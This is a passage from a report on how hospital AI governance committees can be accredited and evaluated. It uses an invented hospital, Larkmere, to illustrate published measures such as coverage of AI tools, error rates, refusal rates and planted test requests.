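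| Monitoring and validation of safety performance | Ongoing quality monitoring; voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | The pharmacist's monthly findings and the inquiry into the swollen-ankles reply |
| Transparency, education and training | Transparency towards patients; staff education and training | Training records and the notice to patients |

Most of this is evidence that a hospital follows procedures. The pharmacist's reports show a reviewer whether the checks took place, but the reviewer would have to read some of the replies to learn whether they were safe. Monitoring comes closest to measuring results, but a hospital can monitor a tool faithfully and still keep it when the results are mediocre. None of the five areas sets a limit on errors or requires care to improve, so the certificate is best understood as a sign that a hospital has certain procedures and can document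 them.

URAC, another US accreditor, opened an AI accreditation in 2025 with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. The split helps committees because a vendor's accreditation covers the vendor's work but not the hospital's own workflow. URAC also focuses on how an organisation manages risk, trains people and monitors its tools. Neither programme replaces a test on Larkmere's own messages.

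The Joint Commission's certification is voluntary, as HIT Consultant notes. The hospitals that apply first will probably be well funded and already confident in their governance. If they later report fewer AI incidents than other hospitals, certification may explain little of the difference. A fairer test would compare the same hospitals before and after they prepared for certification, with an outside team counting errors both times.

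The VA case suggests that an inspection should start with how staff use AI. The inspector general's team looked at the prompts staff were sharing. A certifier that samples only from the hospital's own inventory would miss any tool the hospital had left out as a kind of search engine. The certifier should also ask a few nurses and doctors which AI tools they used that week and check whether those tools are on the list. The case doesn't test the Joint Commission's AI guidance, because although the Commission accredits VA's medical facilities, the guidance was only weeks old when the inspector general began work.

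### What a committee could publish

A committee can't run a large trial each year, but it can publish figures that outsiders can compare and question. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | Example from Larkmere | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of AI tools found in use that have a current review | Interviewers ask 60 staff members which tools they used last week; 14 of the 20 tools they name have a review | Staff may hide unapproved tools |
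| Requests by result | Of 60 requests: 31 approved as submitted, 14 approved after changes, 9 withdrawn, 4 deferred, 2 refused | People may never submit a request they expect to fail |
| Conditions kept | 17 of the 22 checks due this quarter took place | The committee may set only easy conditions |
| Serious errors in messages sent to patients | 1 in 300 sampled replies; the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 percent | Reviewers miss some errors |
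| Time to decision, by risk tier | Median of 9 days for low-risk tools and 70 for high-risk ones | A fast decision may be a careless one |
| Time from the first report of a fault to switching the tool off | 3 hours for the drafting tool | Counts only the faults that somebody reports |
| Benefit compared with the forecast | 28 minutes saved per doctor each month; the request promised 90 | Doctors estimate their own time poorly |

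Coverage should come first because it shows how much the other figures leave out. If the committee has reviewed 14 of 20 tools, its error rates and waiting times describe only those 14. Coverage would also have exposed the problem at VA.

The committee should report the sample size with the error rate, because finding no serious errors in 30 replies is much weaker evidence than finding none in 3,000. It should also keep the same definition of a serious error from year to year, or publish both versions when it changes.

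Counts of incident reports are easy to misread. When VA adds an AI category to its reporting system, the number of AI-related reports will probably rise from zero. That would mean staff had started to notice and record existing problems. A hospital that treated the rise as a failure would soon discourage staff from reporting. Sampling avoids this problem because the pharmacist reads the same number of replies each month, whether or not anyone complains.

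### What a low refusal rate means

Outsiders ask about the number of refusals more often than any other figure, but it is one of the hardest to interpret. Two hypothetical committees could each refuse 5 requests in 100, yet one could be excellent and the other nearly useless.

| Of 100 requests | Careful committee | Careless committee |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests that reach the committee | 5 | 40 |
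| Unsafe requests it refuses | 4 | 4 |
| Safe requests it refuses by mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Total refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe tools it approves | 1 | 36 |

The careful committee sees few unsafe requests because its hospital deals with them earlier. Staff know which uses are off limits, the intake team returns forms that lack evidence, and directors drop or narrow weak ideas after hearing the objections. At the other hospital, every request reaches the committee, which approves nearly all of them.

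A high refusal rate is no better as a target. It may mean that nobody tells staff what the committee expects, so they waste months preparing hopeless requests. A committee that had to refuse one request in five would also find reasons to do so, and would reject some useful tools.

The number of requests changed or withdrawn helps to distinguish the two committees. At Larkmere, people changed 14 requests and withdrew 9, which suggests that the review had an effect even though it led to only two refusals. Removing medicine messages from the drafting pilot was a substantial change, but some of the others could be as trivial as adding a sentence to the training slides, so the committee should publish a few examples.

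A more direct test is to have two reviewers from another hospital read ten approved requests, with the committee's decision removed, and say what they would have decided. If they would have refused four of the ten, the committee should find out why. The reviewers may have misunderstood local conditions, or the committee may have become too ready to approve requests.

Larkmere could also plant a faulty request, much as it planted errors in its doctors' inbox. The chief medical officer could submit a realistic application whose test results come from an older version of the product, or whose sample contains no patients over 65. The members would know that such a test might come during the year, but not which request it was. One planted request would prove little, because even a good committee can miss a flaw. After six or eight, the hospital would have a rough idea of how often its committee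 notices a serious flaw.
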